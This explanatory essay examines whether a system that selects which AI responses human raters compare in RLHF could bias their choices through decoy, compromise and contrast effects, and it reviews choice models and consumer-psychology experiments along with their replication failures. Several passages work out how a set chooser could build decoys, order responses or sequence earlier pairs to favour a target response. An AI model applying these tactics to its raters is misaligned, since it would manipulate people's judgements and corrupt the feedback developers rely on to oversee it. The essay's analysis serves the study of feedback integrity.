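# Decoy and context effects when a system chooses which responses raters compare

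## Who decides which responses a rater compares?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgements of their responses. A rater sees two or more responses to the same prompt and picks one or ranks them, and the developer then trains the model to write more responses like those raters preferred. The responses a rater sees together form the comparison set. The set chooser is whatever selects those responses, which can be an engineer's sampling script, a selection algorithm or a language model.

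Experiments on consumer choice suggest that people do not always judge options purely on their merits, so the set chooser could influence which response raters prefer. Adding a third option to a pair can shift people's choices between the first two. A decoy is a third option that draws choices towards one of them, though hardly anyone picks the decoy itself. A set chooser that favoured one response (the target) over a rival (the competitor) might therefore help the target by choosing which other responses appear with it. No published experiment appears to have planted a decoy among AI responses shown to human raters, so whether this could happen has to be inferred from the choice experiments and from how developers build comparison sets.

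### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in September 2026, describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect raters' comparisons and fit a reward model to them, a second model that gives any response a single score. Finally, the language model writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from where it started.

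Human raters can have a small role in training a language model on their preferences. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts. The last step used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so in that step the raters' preferences affected the language model only through the reward model.

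A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer returns one number instead of text. Write $r(y)$ for the score of response $y$ to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a probability that a rater prefers the first response:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being picked. A lead of one point raises a response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices raters made.

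The same idea extends to a set $S$ of any size. In the logit model, which Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, take as their starting point, the probability of choosing $y$ is its exponentiated score as a share of the total:

$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{z \in S} e^{r(z)}}$$

For rankings, the Plackett-Luce model applies this formula repeatedly. The rater picks the best response from the set, then the best of those left, and so on.

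A standard reward model scores one prompt and one response at a time, no matter how many responses the rater compared. It has no input for the other responses the rater saw, so if a response won partly because of them, training can only attribute the win to the response itself. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative that Lambert also covers, trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model, but those pairs don't record what else the rater saw either.

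### What raters see

Raters most often compare two responses at a time, so there is no third response in the same set to act as a decoy. They typically mark their preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and developers usually keep only which response was preferred, not how strongly.

However, raters have compared larger sets since at least 2019, when *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* included four-way comparisons in its evaluations, with the responses in random order. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to rank between four and nine responses at once. They then split each ranking into all the pairs it implied, a step known as rank-breaking. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

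Rank-breaking discards the context in which a rater formed a preference. The training loss for each pair contains only the two responses' scores, so a preference for A over B that a rater formed with seven other responses in view enters the data exactly as if the rater had seen only A and B. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that pairs from one ranking were not independent. When they shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, and they fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. This change gave the reward model no information about which other responses the rater had seen.

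Outside the annotation firms, ordinary users do some of the rating. Lambert describes ChatGPT asking users which of two completions they prefer, and Midjourney, an image generator, returning several images per request and using the user's selection in later training. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site mainly for evaluating models, visitors judge two responses and may declare a tie. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect a verdict on a single response, with no comparison set.

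Little is known about how the leading companies now choose the responses that raters compare. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Language models now do much of the judging that people once did, but the balance between human and machine raters in the newest systems is not public. Lambert reports that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

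The model being trained commonly supplies the responses that raters compare, whether or not it influences which of them appear together. Developers prefer comparisons among responses from the model family they are training because these data work better than responses from other sources. They often collect the comparisons in rounds, and Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, went through 14.

### Four degrees of control over the set

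Systems vary considerably in how much control they have over which responses a rater compares. Software may draw each response independently or select from a pool of finished responses. A model may write all the candidates together. The system may also tailor the set using information it has about the particular rater.

Traditionally, the responses a rater compares are sampled independently. The 2019 work on fine-tuning drew the responses in its training pairs from a single model, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that candidates in existing preference datasets are typically sampled separately from one or more models. Engineers control this process by choosing which models to sample and how much randomness to use. No response depends on the others in the set, so a decoy could appear only by chance.

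The sets are still not neutral. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from each of 21 models. In 60 to 80% of cases, none of the four reflected traditional values, or none reflected what the World Values Survey literature calls survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security). Yet when the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and offered them hand-curated responses, many chose ones that reflected these values. Leaving a kind of response out of the set prevents raters from choosing it, which is a more direct effect than a decoy has.

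According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original 2017 formulation of RLHF kept several reward predictors and, from a pool of comparisons, sent raters those on which the predictions differed most. Selection is useful because human labels cost money and a comparison with a predictable outcome does little to improve the reward model.

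*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is a recent and much larger version. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models write candidate responses. The reward model, still in training, predicts a score for each response and a margin of uncertainty. A selection rule picks two of the 30, a judge compares them, and the reward model trains on the result before the next batch. One rule the researchers propose randomly draws a plausible score for each response, then pairs the responses with the highest and lowest draws to compare a probably strong response with a probably weak one. The resulting datasets matched or beat those of earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the annotations.

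The system in training thus already chooses the sets, in that its own estimates determine which responses the judge sees. However, the judge in these experiments was a language model rather than a person, and the sets were pairs. The researchers also wrote the selection rule, which favours informative comparisons regardless of which response wins.

In joint writing, a single model writes all the candidates for a prompt together, taking the others into account as it writes each one. Zhang and colleagues used this to make candidates less alike than independent samples. They instructed the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with at least one response reflecting traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and for survival values from 30% to 53%.

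The change in the candidate sets also affected training. The researchers used a judge model to label the comparisons according to one set of values at a time, then fine-tuned language models on those labels. The tuned models beat their originals roughly 70 to 90% of the time when the candidates were written jointly, but only about as often as chance when they were sampled independently. The judge and the prompts were the same throughout, so the difference came from the candidates.

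Zhang and colleagues then used joint writing to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 human annotators. Each annotator chose one response from four. In the first turn of every conversation, a model had written three of the four together, and the fourth was a default response from Llama. The model chose the wording of its three responses, following the researchers' instruction. The researchers wanted to widen the choice, and nothing suggests that any of these sets contains a deliberate decoy. But a model that writes responses together could construct a decoy by including a slightly worse version of one of them, which a system could not do in the arrangements described earlier.

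A system can also choose which responses to show based on what it knows about the rater. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, built a tutoring system with six teaching styles, including a rigorous prover and a Socratic guide. For each question, the system shows answers in two of the styles, which it picks using the student's choices so far and earlier students' sessions. It is designed to show answers the student will like, and on this measure it closed 44 to 48% of the gap between random pairs and the best possible pairs. A language model played all the students, so the result shows that such a system can learn from choices, but not how well it would learn real people's preferences.

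Other designs use knowledge of the rater to learn faster. The method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) shows a new user the pair on which its prediction of that user's preference is least certain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, describes methods that choose the comparison and the annotator jointly. The set chooser can then look for a rater who suits the set instead of fitting the set to the rater.

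In all of these adaptive designs, researchers set the algorithm's goal and the algorithm selected the next comparison. Companies that offer users several drafts could do the same with those users, since they keep the records and run the software. It is not publicly known whether any of them do.

### What a third option is allowed to do

The logit model makes a strong assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which the ratio between two options' choice probabilities does not depend on what else is in the set. This follows from the formula, because dividing one option's probability by the other's cancels the sum over the set and leaves only the two scores.

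Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example about guessing someone's favourite pet. Suppose that half of people choose "dog" and half choose "cat", and then "feline" is added as a clone of "cat", meaning that people regard the two as equivalent. The logit model gives all three options the same score and therefore a third of the choices each, which implies that some people stopped choosing "dog" because a synonym for "cat" was added. More plausibly, "dog" keeps its half while "cat" and "feline" get a quarter each. The ratio of "dog" to "cat" then rises from 1 to 2, which violates IIA even though nobody has chosen irrationally. Xu and colleagues trace failures of reward models on larger sets to the IIA assumption.

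Regularity is a weaker condition, which requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. The plausible pet lovers satisfy it, since "dog" stays at 50% and "cat" falls. If "dog" had risen to 55% when "feline" was added, regularity would have failed too. The logit model always satisfies regularity, because every added option increases the sum in the denominator and shrinks every existing share.

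A made-up case will serve to put sizes on these ideas. A user asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle, and raters care about how brief and how thorough the answer is. Four possible responses have these scores out of 10:

| Response | Brevity | Thoroughness |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 8 | 5 |
| Competitor | 5 | 8 |
| Decoy | 7 | 4 |
| Extreme option | 10 | 2 |

When raters compare only the target and the competitor, the target wins 45% of the time, which puts the competitor 0.2 points ahead in the logit model. All of these numbers are invented.

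The decoy is longer and less detailed than the target but shorter than the competitor, so only the target is clearly better than it. The extreme option is even shorter and less detailed than the target, which makes the target the middle choice.

Suppose the set chooser adds the decoy and 4% of raters pick it. Under IIA, the other 96% must split in the old proportion, which gives the target 43.2% and the competitor 52.8%. A split of 45% for the target and 51% for the competitor would violate IIA but not regularity, and the target would still lose. To overtake the competitor, the target needs more than 48%, which would violate regularity because its share in the plain pair was 45%. Without such a violation, the target could come out ahead only if the decoy took more than 10% of the choices, which is a lot for a response that is worse than the target in every respect.

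## What are the attraction, compromise and contrast effects?

Consumer researchers have studied how the other available options affect people's choices for about 50 years, and Evangelidis, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) call the evidence extensive in *50 Years of Context Effects*. Three effects could help a system that chooses which responses raters compare. In the attraction effect, people choose an option more often when one that is plainly worse than it is added. In the compromise effect, they choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one. In tradeoff contrast, they choose an option more often when other comparisons make its tradeoff between two qualities look favorable.

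In all the original experiments, students chose among products described by a few facts, such as price and a quality rating, so applying the results to the kettle example is an inference.

### A worse option that helps its neighbour

In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. In one beer problem, the target cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100. The competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70. The decoy cost $1.80 and was rated 40, so it was worse than the target but cheaper than the competitor.

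Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. The gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets, and one car's share rose from 44% to 66%. But the target gained in only 18 of the 24 combinations of product and decoy, and one beer's share fell from 43% to 35% after the researchers added a decoy meant to help it.

Two weeks later, 93 of the students made the same choices again without the decoys. The effect was smaller this time. Targets won 53% of choices, down from 56% with a decoy present, and the competitors' share rose from 42% to 47%. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers.

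Even this small rise, from 53% to 56%, violates regularity as well as IIA. The decoys took 2% of the choices, so under IIA the target's share should have fallen to about 52%. A share of 52.5% would have violated only IIA, and differences in taste can cause that without anyone choosing inconsistently, as with "dog" and "cat" in the earlier example. But Simonson and Tversky point out in *Choice in Context* (1992) that regularity would hold for the whole group if each person picked the option they valued most and the other options available didn't affect how much they valued each one. The rise therefore suggests that the decoy changed how some students valued the options.

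As late as 1977, the psychologist Duncan Luce described regularity as the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not disproved. Huber and colleagues think earlier experiments missed the violation because the added options were ones people wanted. Such an option takes votes from the existing ones, which can hide any help it gives them. This is less of a problem with a decoy, which takes hardly any votes because almost nobody picks it.

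The effect also depended on whether the decoy was worse than the target on price, quality or both. Decoys that matched the target's price but had a lower quality rating raised the target's share by 13 points, whether the rating was 10 or 20 points lower. Decoys with the target's quality rating but a higher price raised it by only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Decoys that were worse on both raised it by 8 points, perhaps because students had to check two facts to see that the target was better.

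The decoy in the kettle example is of this last kind, since it scores one point below the target on both brevity and thoroughness. If the beer results carried over, a set chooser would do better with a decoy that was as brief as the target but clearly less thorough. The target is weak on thoroughness, and such a decoy would make that weakness look less serious.

### A near-copy usually hurts

The attraction effect was surprising because an added option normally hurts the option it most resembles. Amos Tversky explained this similarity effect in 1972 with a model called elimination by aspects. In this model, a person picks one feature that matters to them, discards every option without it, and repeats until one option is left. Similar options tend to be kept or discarded together, so they divide the same supporters between them.

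In the kettle comparison, a reworded copy of the target would split the target's votes, as "feline" split the votes for "cat". The target's share might fall from 45% to about 23% while the competitor keeps its 55%.

A decoy and a near-copy both resemble the target, but raters can see that a decoy is worse than the target. If a set chooser makes the decoy too good, or its flaw too hard to notice, the decoy could take votes from the target.

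### Becoming the middle option

An added option can help the target without being worse than it. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted that an option would gain share when an added option made it the middle choice, and tested this on 372 marketing students at three American universities. The products were televisions, apartments, calculators, calculator batteries and mouthwash. On average, an option's share was 17.5 points higher when it was in the middle, and nine of the 11 differences were statistically significant.

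One of the calculators had 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair within two years. When the other two options were a simpler, more reliable model and a more elaborate, less reliable one, 48% of people chose it. When it was the simplest of the three, only 26% did. The gap was partly due to the different rivals, since hardly anyone wanted the simplest model in the first set. Simonson and Tversky later compared the calculator only with the 24-function model, which appeared in both sets. Its share of the choices between those two was 51% when it was the middle option and 37% when it wasn't, a difference of 14 points instead of 22.

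The battery problem was a cleaner test because the extra battery was listed but unavailable, so students couldn't choose it. With no third battery listed, 57% of students chose a battery that lasted 12 hours and had a 2% risk of corrosion over one that lasted 14 hours and had a 4% risk. The 12-hour battery's share rose to 66% when the list included a 10-hour battery with no risk, and fell to 40% when it included a 16-hour battery with a 6% risk.

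Simonson and Tversky found the same pattern with real cameras from a shop catalogue. Students split evenly between a $170 Minolta and a $240 one. When another group could also choose a $470 model, 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. Among students who chose one of the original two cameras, the share choosing the $240 camera rose from 50% to 72%. Its share of all choices rose by only 7 points, which is too little to establish a regularity violation in groups of just over 100 people.

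For a set chooser, this means the compromise effect can change the winner without violating regularity. Suppose the extreme response in the kettle example attracts 20% of raters. The target then needs just over 40% to beat the competitor, which is less than the 45% it had in the plain pair but more than the 36% it would get under IIA. For the target to win, the extreme response must take more than 15 of its 20 percentage points from the competitor, even though it resembles the target more.

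Adding a middle option can hurt one extreme more than the other. Simonson and Tversky found that many people avoided the lowest quality on offer but didn't mind the highest price. In one experiment, a cheap cassette player and an expensive one were about equally popular as a pair. After the researchers added a mid-priced player, the expensive one was nearly five times as popular as the cheap one. They call this polarization and suspect that people give more weight to the quality they are buying the product for. If raters cared most about thoroughness, they might likewise avoid the least thorough of three responses but tolerate the longest.

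### Having to justify a choice

Simonson also tested whether these effects grow when people expect to defend their choices. He told some students that their choices would be confidential. He had others put their names on the questionnaire and told them that the class would evaluate their decisions and might ask for reasons.

Expecting scrutiny strengthened the attraction effect. In the confidential group, 59% chose one car when the decoy favoured it and 29% when the decoy favoured its rival. In the group expecting scrutiny, the shares were 65% and 17%. Across the two beers and two cars in this part of the study, expecting scrutiny widened the gap by about 17 points.

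The compromise effect was stronger under scrutiny in a pilot with 147 students, but in the main study the difference averaged only 2.6 points and was not significant. The threat of scrutiny may have been too weak, since students in the scrutiny group rated their chance of having to justify their choices at only 4.2 out of 10. The effect did grow significantly under scrutiny at Simonson's own university, where the threat seems to have been more convincing.

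A follow-up with 100 psychology students suggests another reason. The students expected the class to criticize a middle choice less, but they didn't think it would be easier to justify. Some described people who habitually pick the middle as "wishy washy". An option that beats another in every respect is easier to defend.

*Context Effects without Context* (2005) adds that the influence of justification on these effects depends on attribute balance, meaning how evenly an option scores across its attributes. Raters who must write explanations, or whose supervisors check their work, are in a similar position to Simonson's students. If his result carries over to them, a developer who asks for reasons to encourage careful judgements could also make a decoy more effective.

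### Contrast with other options and earlier choices

Simonson and Tversky proposed that people judge a tradeoff between two qualities by comparing it with others they have seen. Their 22 experiments each had between 100 and 220 participants, mostly students. Some tested contrasts within a set of options, and others tested the influence of sets seen earlier.

The petrol experiment shows how contrast differs from compromise. Students chose among fuels of 87, 90 and 93 octane after reading that higher octane improves the performance of most cars. The 87-octane fuel cost $1.01 a gallon and the 93-octane fuel $1.21. When the middle fuel cost $1.08, 61% preferred it to the cheapest in a pair, and it took 71% of the choices between those two when all three were offered. At $1.14, 42% preferred it to the cheapest in a pair, but it took only 32% in the set of three. The fuel was in the middle both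 times, but at the higher price its extra octane looked expensive. These shifts were modest, and only some were statistically significant.

In the kettle example, both effects favour the target once the extreme response is added. Moving from the competitor to the target gains three points of brevity and loses three of thoroughness. Moving from the target to the extreme response gains only two points of brevity and also loses three of thoroughness, so the move to the target loses less thoroughness for each point of brevity gained.

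Earlier choices produced some of the largest shifts in these experiments. Students first chose between two computers, then all chose between one with 640K of memory for $1,000 and one with 720K for $1,200. When extra memory had been very expensive in the first pair, 62% chose the computer with more memory, compared with 32% when it had been cheap.

This change may have been sensible, since shoppers can learn about prices from what they have just seen. Simonson and Tversky therefore repeated the test with gifts that combined cash and coupons for books or CDs, where students could not learn from earlier offers what a coupon was worth to them. In the final choices, an extra coupon always cost $10 in cash. The gift with more cash was chosen by 73% of students after three earlier choices in which each coupon had cost $5, but by 47% after choices in which each had cost $15.

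This could matter for training language models because a system that controls the order of a rater's tasks could use an earlier pair to influence a later one, without a third response. It might first offer a choice between a long, very thorough response and one that was barely shorter but much less thorough. After seeing so much thoroughness lost for so little brevity, the rater might find the target's even trade between the two attractive in the next pair. However, Simonson and Tversky's students compared the same kind of product, described by the same two numbers, several times in a row. Raters usually move between unrelated prompts and must judge how brief or thorough each response is, so the influence may not carry over.

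*Social Decoys*, a set of seven experiments on hiring, cites some evidence of carry-over in a judging task. In a study of real interviews with business school applicants, interviewers' ratings of a candidate varied with the ratings given to candidates seen earlier that day. *A unifying Bayesian account of contextual effects in value-based choice* tries to explain both kinds of contrast by deriving the influence of other options in the set and that of past options from the same principles.

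### How researchers measure an effect

One method is to compare a plain pair with a set of three. Another is to use two sets of three, one with a decoy for the target and one with a decoy for the competitor. Simonson's attraction experiment allows both comparisons. These are the shares of all students who chose each option, combining the confidential and scrutiny groups:

| Option | Plain pair | Decoy favours this option | Decoy favours its rival |
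|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, $1.90 | 31% | 43% | 19% |
| Beer, $2.80 | 69% | 77% | 55% |
| Car, 24 miles per gallon | 39% | 62% | 23% |
| Car, 33 miles per gallon | 61% | 76% | 33% |

Compared with the plain pair, the more economical car's share rose 15 points when the decoy favoured it and fell 28 points when the decoy favoured its rival, a difference of 43 points between the two decoy sets. If a neutral system would have shown raters the plain pair, a system that chooses the set to help this car raises its share by 15 points. The 43-point difference is how far the result could move between two systems that favour opposite cars.

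Only a comparison with a plain pair tests regularity directly, but a pair differs from a set of three in more than the decoy. With three options, people have more to read and may use a different method to decide. Comparing two sets of three avoids this problem, but on its own it can't show whether the target gained from its own decoy or lost from its rival's, and it can miss any effect the decoys share. The first experiment in *Social Decoys* allowed both comparisons by randomly assigning 773 people to see two job candidates alone or with one of four decoys, two for each candidate.

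Researchers also have to decide how to count votes for the added option. The target's share of all votes can fall simply because the new option is popular, which hides any help the target received. Its share of the votes for the original two options avoids this problem, but can change simply because the new option appeals more to supporters of one than of the other.

Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022) write in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* that researchers have traditionally measured context effects as the change in preference for a target between two choice sets. They argue that a common version of this measure has methodological pitfalls and propose alternatives.

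Pooling the results of two sets can create an apparent attraction effect where there is none. Suppose people always prefer A to B by four to one, and 100 people see each set. In the set meant to help A, nobody picks the decoy, so A gets 80 votes and B gets 20. In the set meant to help B, the decoy takes 40 votes, so A gets 48 and B gets 12. When the sets are pooled, the favoured options have 92 of the 160 votes not cast for decoys, or 57.5%, which looks like an attraction effect. Averaging the favoured option's share in each set, 80% and 20%, gives the correct answer of 50%, meaning no effect.

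Huber and colleagues found that people tested twice may remember their earlier answers. Using separate groups avoids this problem but requires more participants. Even a sound measure describes the effects only in its own experimental setting. In *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth argue that apparently irrelevant changes to the setting can alter the effects.

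### Why the effects might occur

Simonson argues that people who can't decide how to weigh two qualities look for a good reason to choose. One such reason is that an option beats another on everything, which holds whatever a person's tastes are. Another is that an option is a compromise. Simonson used this account to predict the compromise effect before he tested for it, which is a point in its favour that the other accounts lack. When he asked students to think aloud, those who picked the middle option talked for longer and mostly cited its position as their reason. If this account is right, the effects should be stronger when people are uncertain or expect scrutiny, and weaker when they have firm preferences.

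Simonson and Tversky instead proposed that the set changes the values people assign to the options. In their model, the value of option $y$ in set $S$ is

$$V_S(y) = \sum_i w_i^S \, f_i\big(v_i(y_i) - v_i(m_i^S)\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the option's score on quality $i$, $v_i$ turns that score into a value, and $m_i^S$ is the lowest score on that quality in the set. The weight $w_i^S$ depends on both the person's usual exchange rate between the qualities and the average exchange rate in the set, which produces tradeoff contrast. The function $f_i$ produces the compromise effect if each extra point above the lowest score counts for less than the one before.

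To see the compromise part at work, suppose that brevity and thoroughness always have equal weight, that values equal scores, and that $f_i$ is the square root. The kettle responses then have these values:

| Comparison set | Target | Competitor | Added response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pair | 1.73 | 1.73 | none |
| With the decoy | 2.73 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| With the extreme option | 3.46 | 2.45 | 2.24 |

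The target and competitor tie in the plain pair. Each added response lowers the minimum for thoroughness, so the target gets credit for thoroughness that previously counted for nothing. The competitor gains less because it was already far above the minimum. The square root is only one possible choice, but the example shows how an added response can change the order of two others without changing their quality.

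Huber and colleagues considered a simpler explanation, that the decoy works by widening the range of ratings. In the beer problem, the competitor's quality rating was 20 points higher than the target's. A decoy rated 40 widened the range from 20 points to 30, which might have made that lead look smaller. If so, widening the range further should have helped the target more, but decoys rated 40 and 30 worked equally well. Simonson and Tversky cite later work that also found no significant effect of range. The idea has survived because a 1995 meta-analysis by Heath and Chatterjee did find signs of range effects.

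People might also compare the options two at a time and count wins. In the kettle example, the target gets three wins, because it beats the competitor on brevity and the decoy on both qualities. The competitor gets two, because it beats each of the others on thoroughness. Counting wins therefore predicts an attraction effect. It doesn't predict a compromise effect, because when the extreme response replaces the decoy, each response gets two wins.

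A decoy may also work by drawing attention to the quality on which the target is strong, leading people to give that quality more weight. *Social Decoys* reports that changing how often people saw each candidate's warmth and competence ratings could mimic a decoy's effect with no third candidate present. If attention affects raters in the same way, a system might be able to sway their choice between two responses by highlighting one quality.

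Two further experiments make it harder to explain these effects as deliberate reasoning about purchases. *Context effects on choice under cognitive load* had 96 people shop for groceries online, memorizing a telephone number before half of their choices. The participants found those choices harder, but the attraction and compromise effects stayed just as large. The memory task should have weakened the effects if they depended on careful reasoning, or strengthened them if they were shortcuts to save effort. Trueblood and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found attraction, compromise and similarity effects when people judged the sizes of rectangles. Those judgements have a correct answer, so the effects do not require personal taste.

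## How reliable are these effects?

Other researchers have struggled to repeat several of these results, including the one with rectangles. Most of the dispute concerns the attraction effect. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993) considered the evidence for it mixed, though they believed the effect was more than a laboratory artifact. Doubts grew in 2014, when two research teams reported dozens of failed attempts to produce it. Huber, Payne and Puto, who had discovered the effect, defended their finding the same year.

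Most of the successful experiments described each option with two numbers. A rater comparing answers about descaling a kettle sees no such numbers, so a system's ability to influence the rater by choosing which answers to show depends partly on whether decoys work without them.

### Numbers, pictures and tastes

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies with options that people could taste, see or recognize, including drinks, fruit, hotel rooms and films. Each participant chose from either a pair or the same pair plus a decoy, and samples ranged from 68 to 681 people. None of the studies produced an attraction effect. The decoy lowered the target's share about as often as it raised it. Even a modest effect should have raised the target's share in most of the studies, although a small sample could obscure it in any one of them.

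The researchers then offered the same options in two formats. In the larger of two gambling experiments, people chose between a 73% chance of winning $12 and a 28% chance of winning $33, and the decoy was a 28% chance of winning $30. Some participants read the chances as percentages and others saw them as the shaded part of a wheel. In a similar experiment with televisions, people saw either a rating of the picture quality or a photo of the picture. These are the target's shares:

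| Experiment | Format | Plain pair | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, 507 people | Percentages | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles, 507 people | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, 791 people | Percentages | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles, 791 people | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions, 240 people | Ratings | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions, 240 people | Photos | 53% | 35% |

All three increases with numbers were statistically significant, but none of the changes with wheels or photos were, although the fall for televisions came close. When the researchers repeated the television experiment with 4,033 web users, the decoy again helped the target when the televisions were described with ratings and had no effect when they were shown in photos. That result depends on a correction for people who seemed to be answering at random.

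In the gambling results, the formats differed mainly in the plain pair, where people who read percentages were less willing to take the risky gamble. With the decoy present, the target's share was almost the same in both formats. The wheel may have made a low chance of winning look less discouraging, so the decoy had little further effect. This explanation does not fit the television results, where the target's shares in the two formats were far apart with the decoy present.

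Frederick and colleagues suggest that people need numbers to notice that one option costs more than another per unit of quality. If so, tradeoff contrast should also weaken without numbers. To test whether people could supply the numbers themselves, they asked them to estimate what they saw before choosing. The decoy then raised the target's share from 34% to 41% with photos of television pictures, but still had no effect with gambles. Asking raters to score each response for brevity and thoroughness before they pick one might therefore make a decoy more effective, though nobody has shown this for AI responses.

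Across all their work, the researchers found the effect in four of five cases that used only numbers, two of five that added a picture or verbal description, and none of the 27 where people had to experience or perceive at least one quality. Those 27 included attempted replications of earlier studies that had found the effect with less artificial materials, among them the rectangle experiment. The researchers also failed to reproduce a well-known classroom demonstration from Dan Ariely's book *Predictably Irrational*, in which a decoy raised an option's share from 32% to 84%.

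The other team, Yang and Lynn (2014), reached a similar conclusion in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*. They tried to produce the effect 91 times, using 23 kinds of product, and found it reliably in 11 of those attempts. Chance alone would produce four or five significant results in 91 tests at the usual 5% threshold, so the effect was probably not entirely absent. But the studies were large enough that a dependable effect should have produced significant results more often. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions both made the effect much smaller, and the finding about verbal descriptions is more worrying for a set chooser whose options are text.

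### The discoverers' reply

Huber, Payne and Puto replied that an attraction effect needs certain conditions, which many of the failed tests did not meet. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, list four obstacles from the reply:

- People may already have a strong preference between the target and the competitor.
- They may not notice that the target beats the decoy.
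- They may differ widely in how they weigh the qualities.
- They may strongly like or dislike the decoy itself.

These conditions are reasonable, since someone who dislikes the target is unlikely to choose it just because a worse version appears beside it. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) similarly describe the research as clearly limited because it covers only people who are nearly indifferent between the main options.

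The reply explains some of the failures better than others. In the smaller gambling experiment, the decoy had a 23% chance of winning and the target 28%, a difference that people could easily miss on a wheel. In the larger experiment, the two had the same chance and the decoy paid $3 less, yet the decoy still had no effect when people saw wheels. Strong preferences don't explain this either. Without the decoy, the target's share of choices was closer to half with wheels than with percentages. Strong preferences on both sides can also produce an even split, but the same gambles produced an effect when people read percentages.

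Researchers could also use these conditions after the fact to excuse any failure to find the effect. Trendl and colleagues avoided this in 2021 by designing their experiment to meet all the conditions in advance. Participants chose among films they knew by title rather than by a pair of numbers. The decoy shared genres with the target, and people had rated it at least three points lower than both other films on a seven-point scale. Only 4.3% of choices went to the decoy, so participants evidently recognized it as worse. Rath and colleagues report that the attraction effect was precisely zero.

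The reply therefore successfully defends the original experiments but does not show that the effect is common elsewhere. Even if Huber and colleagues are right about every condition, a system that chooses which responses raters compare would need two closely matched responses and a decoy that raters recognise as worse but do not find off-putting to produce the effect. Close matches might be the easiest to arrange, because some selection methods already look for comparisons whose outcome is hard to predict.

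### When a decoy hurts the target

In one of Frederick and colleagues' studies, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid. Adding a half-strength grape drink lowered the share choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%. The drop fell just short of statistical significance, but the researchers suspect that such reversals, which they call repulsion effects, may be more common than attraction effects outside artificial experiments. A bad option can make similar options less appealing, so in the kettle comparison, a careless short answer might make raters suspicious of short answers in general, including the target.

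Other reversals depend on where the options appear. Spektor and colleagues reported in 2018 and 2022 that decoys hurt the target when people compared shapes placed at the corners of a triangle. Reversals also occur when shapes appear in a row. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reanalysis by Evans and colleagues of an experiment that used all six left-to-right orders. The decoy strongly hurt the target when the competitor stood between them. When the target and decoy were neighbours, the decoy strongly helped the target in three of the four orders and had little effect in the other. Averaged over all six orders, the decoy helped slightly.

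If raters respond to position in the same way, controlling the order of the responses would help the system almost as much as choosing which ones appear. Randomizing the order would mix favourable and unfavourable positions, leaving only the small average effect.

How information is grouped may also matter. In a 2019 study, Cataldo and Cohen described options with bar graphs. The attraction effect appeared when they grouped the bars by quality, so that people could compare every option on one quality at a time, but disappeared when they grouped the bars by option. Liu and Trueblood, in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, cite the same study as an example of reversals. Raters normally see whole responses, which is closer to grouping by option.

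Later results complicate this finding. Hasan and colleagues reanalysed five further experiments by Cataldo and Cohen. In the two that used graphs, the decoy helped the target when the bars were grouped by quality. When the bars were grouped by option, it weakly hurt the target in one of the two. In the three that used numbers, the decoy had no overall effect in two and a weak positive effect in the third.

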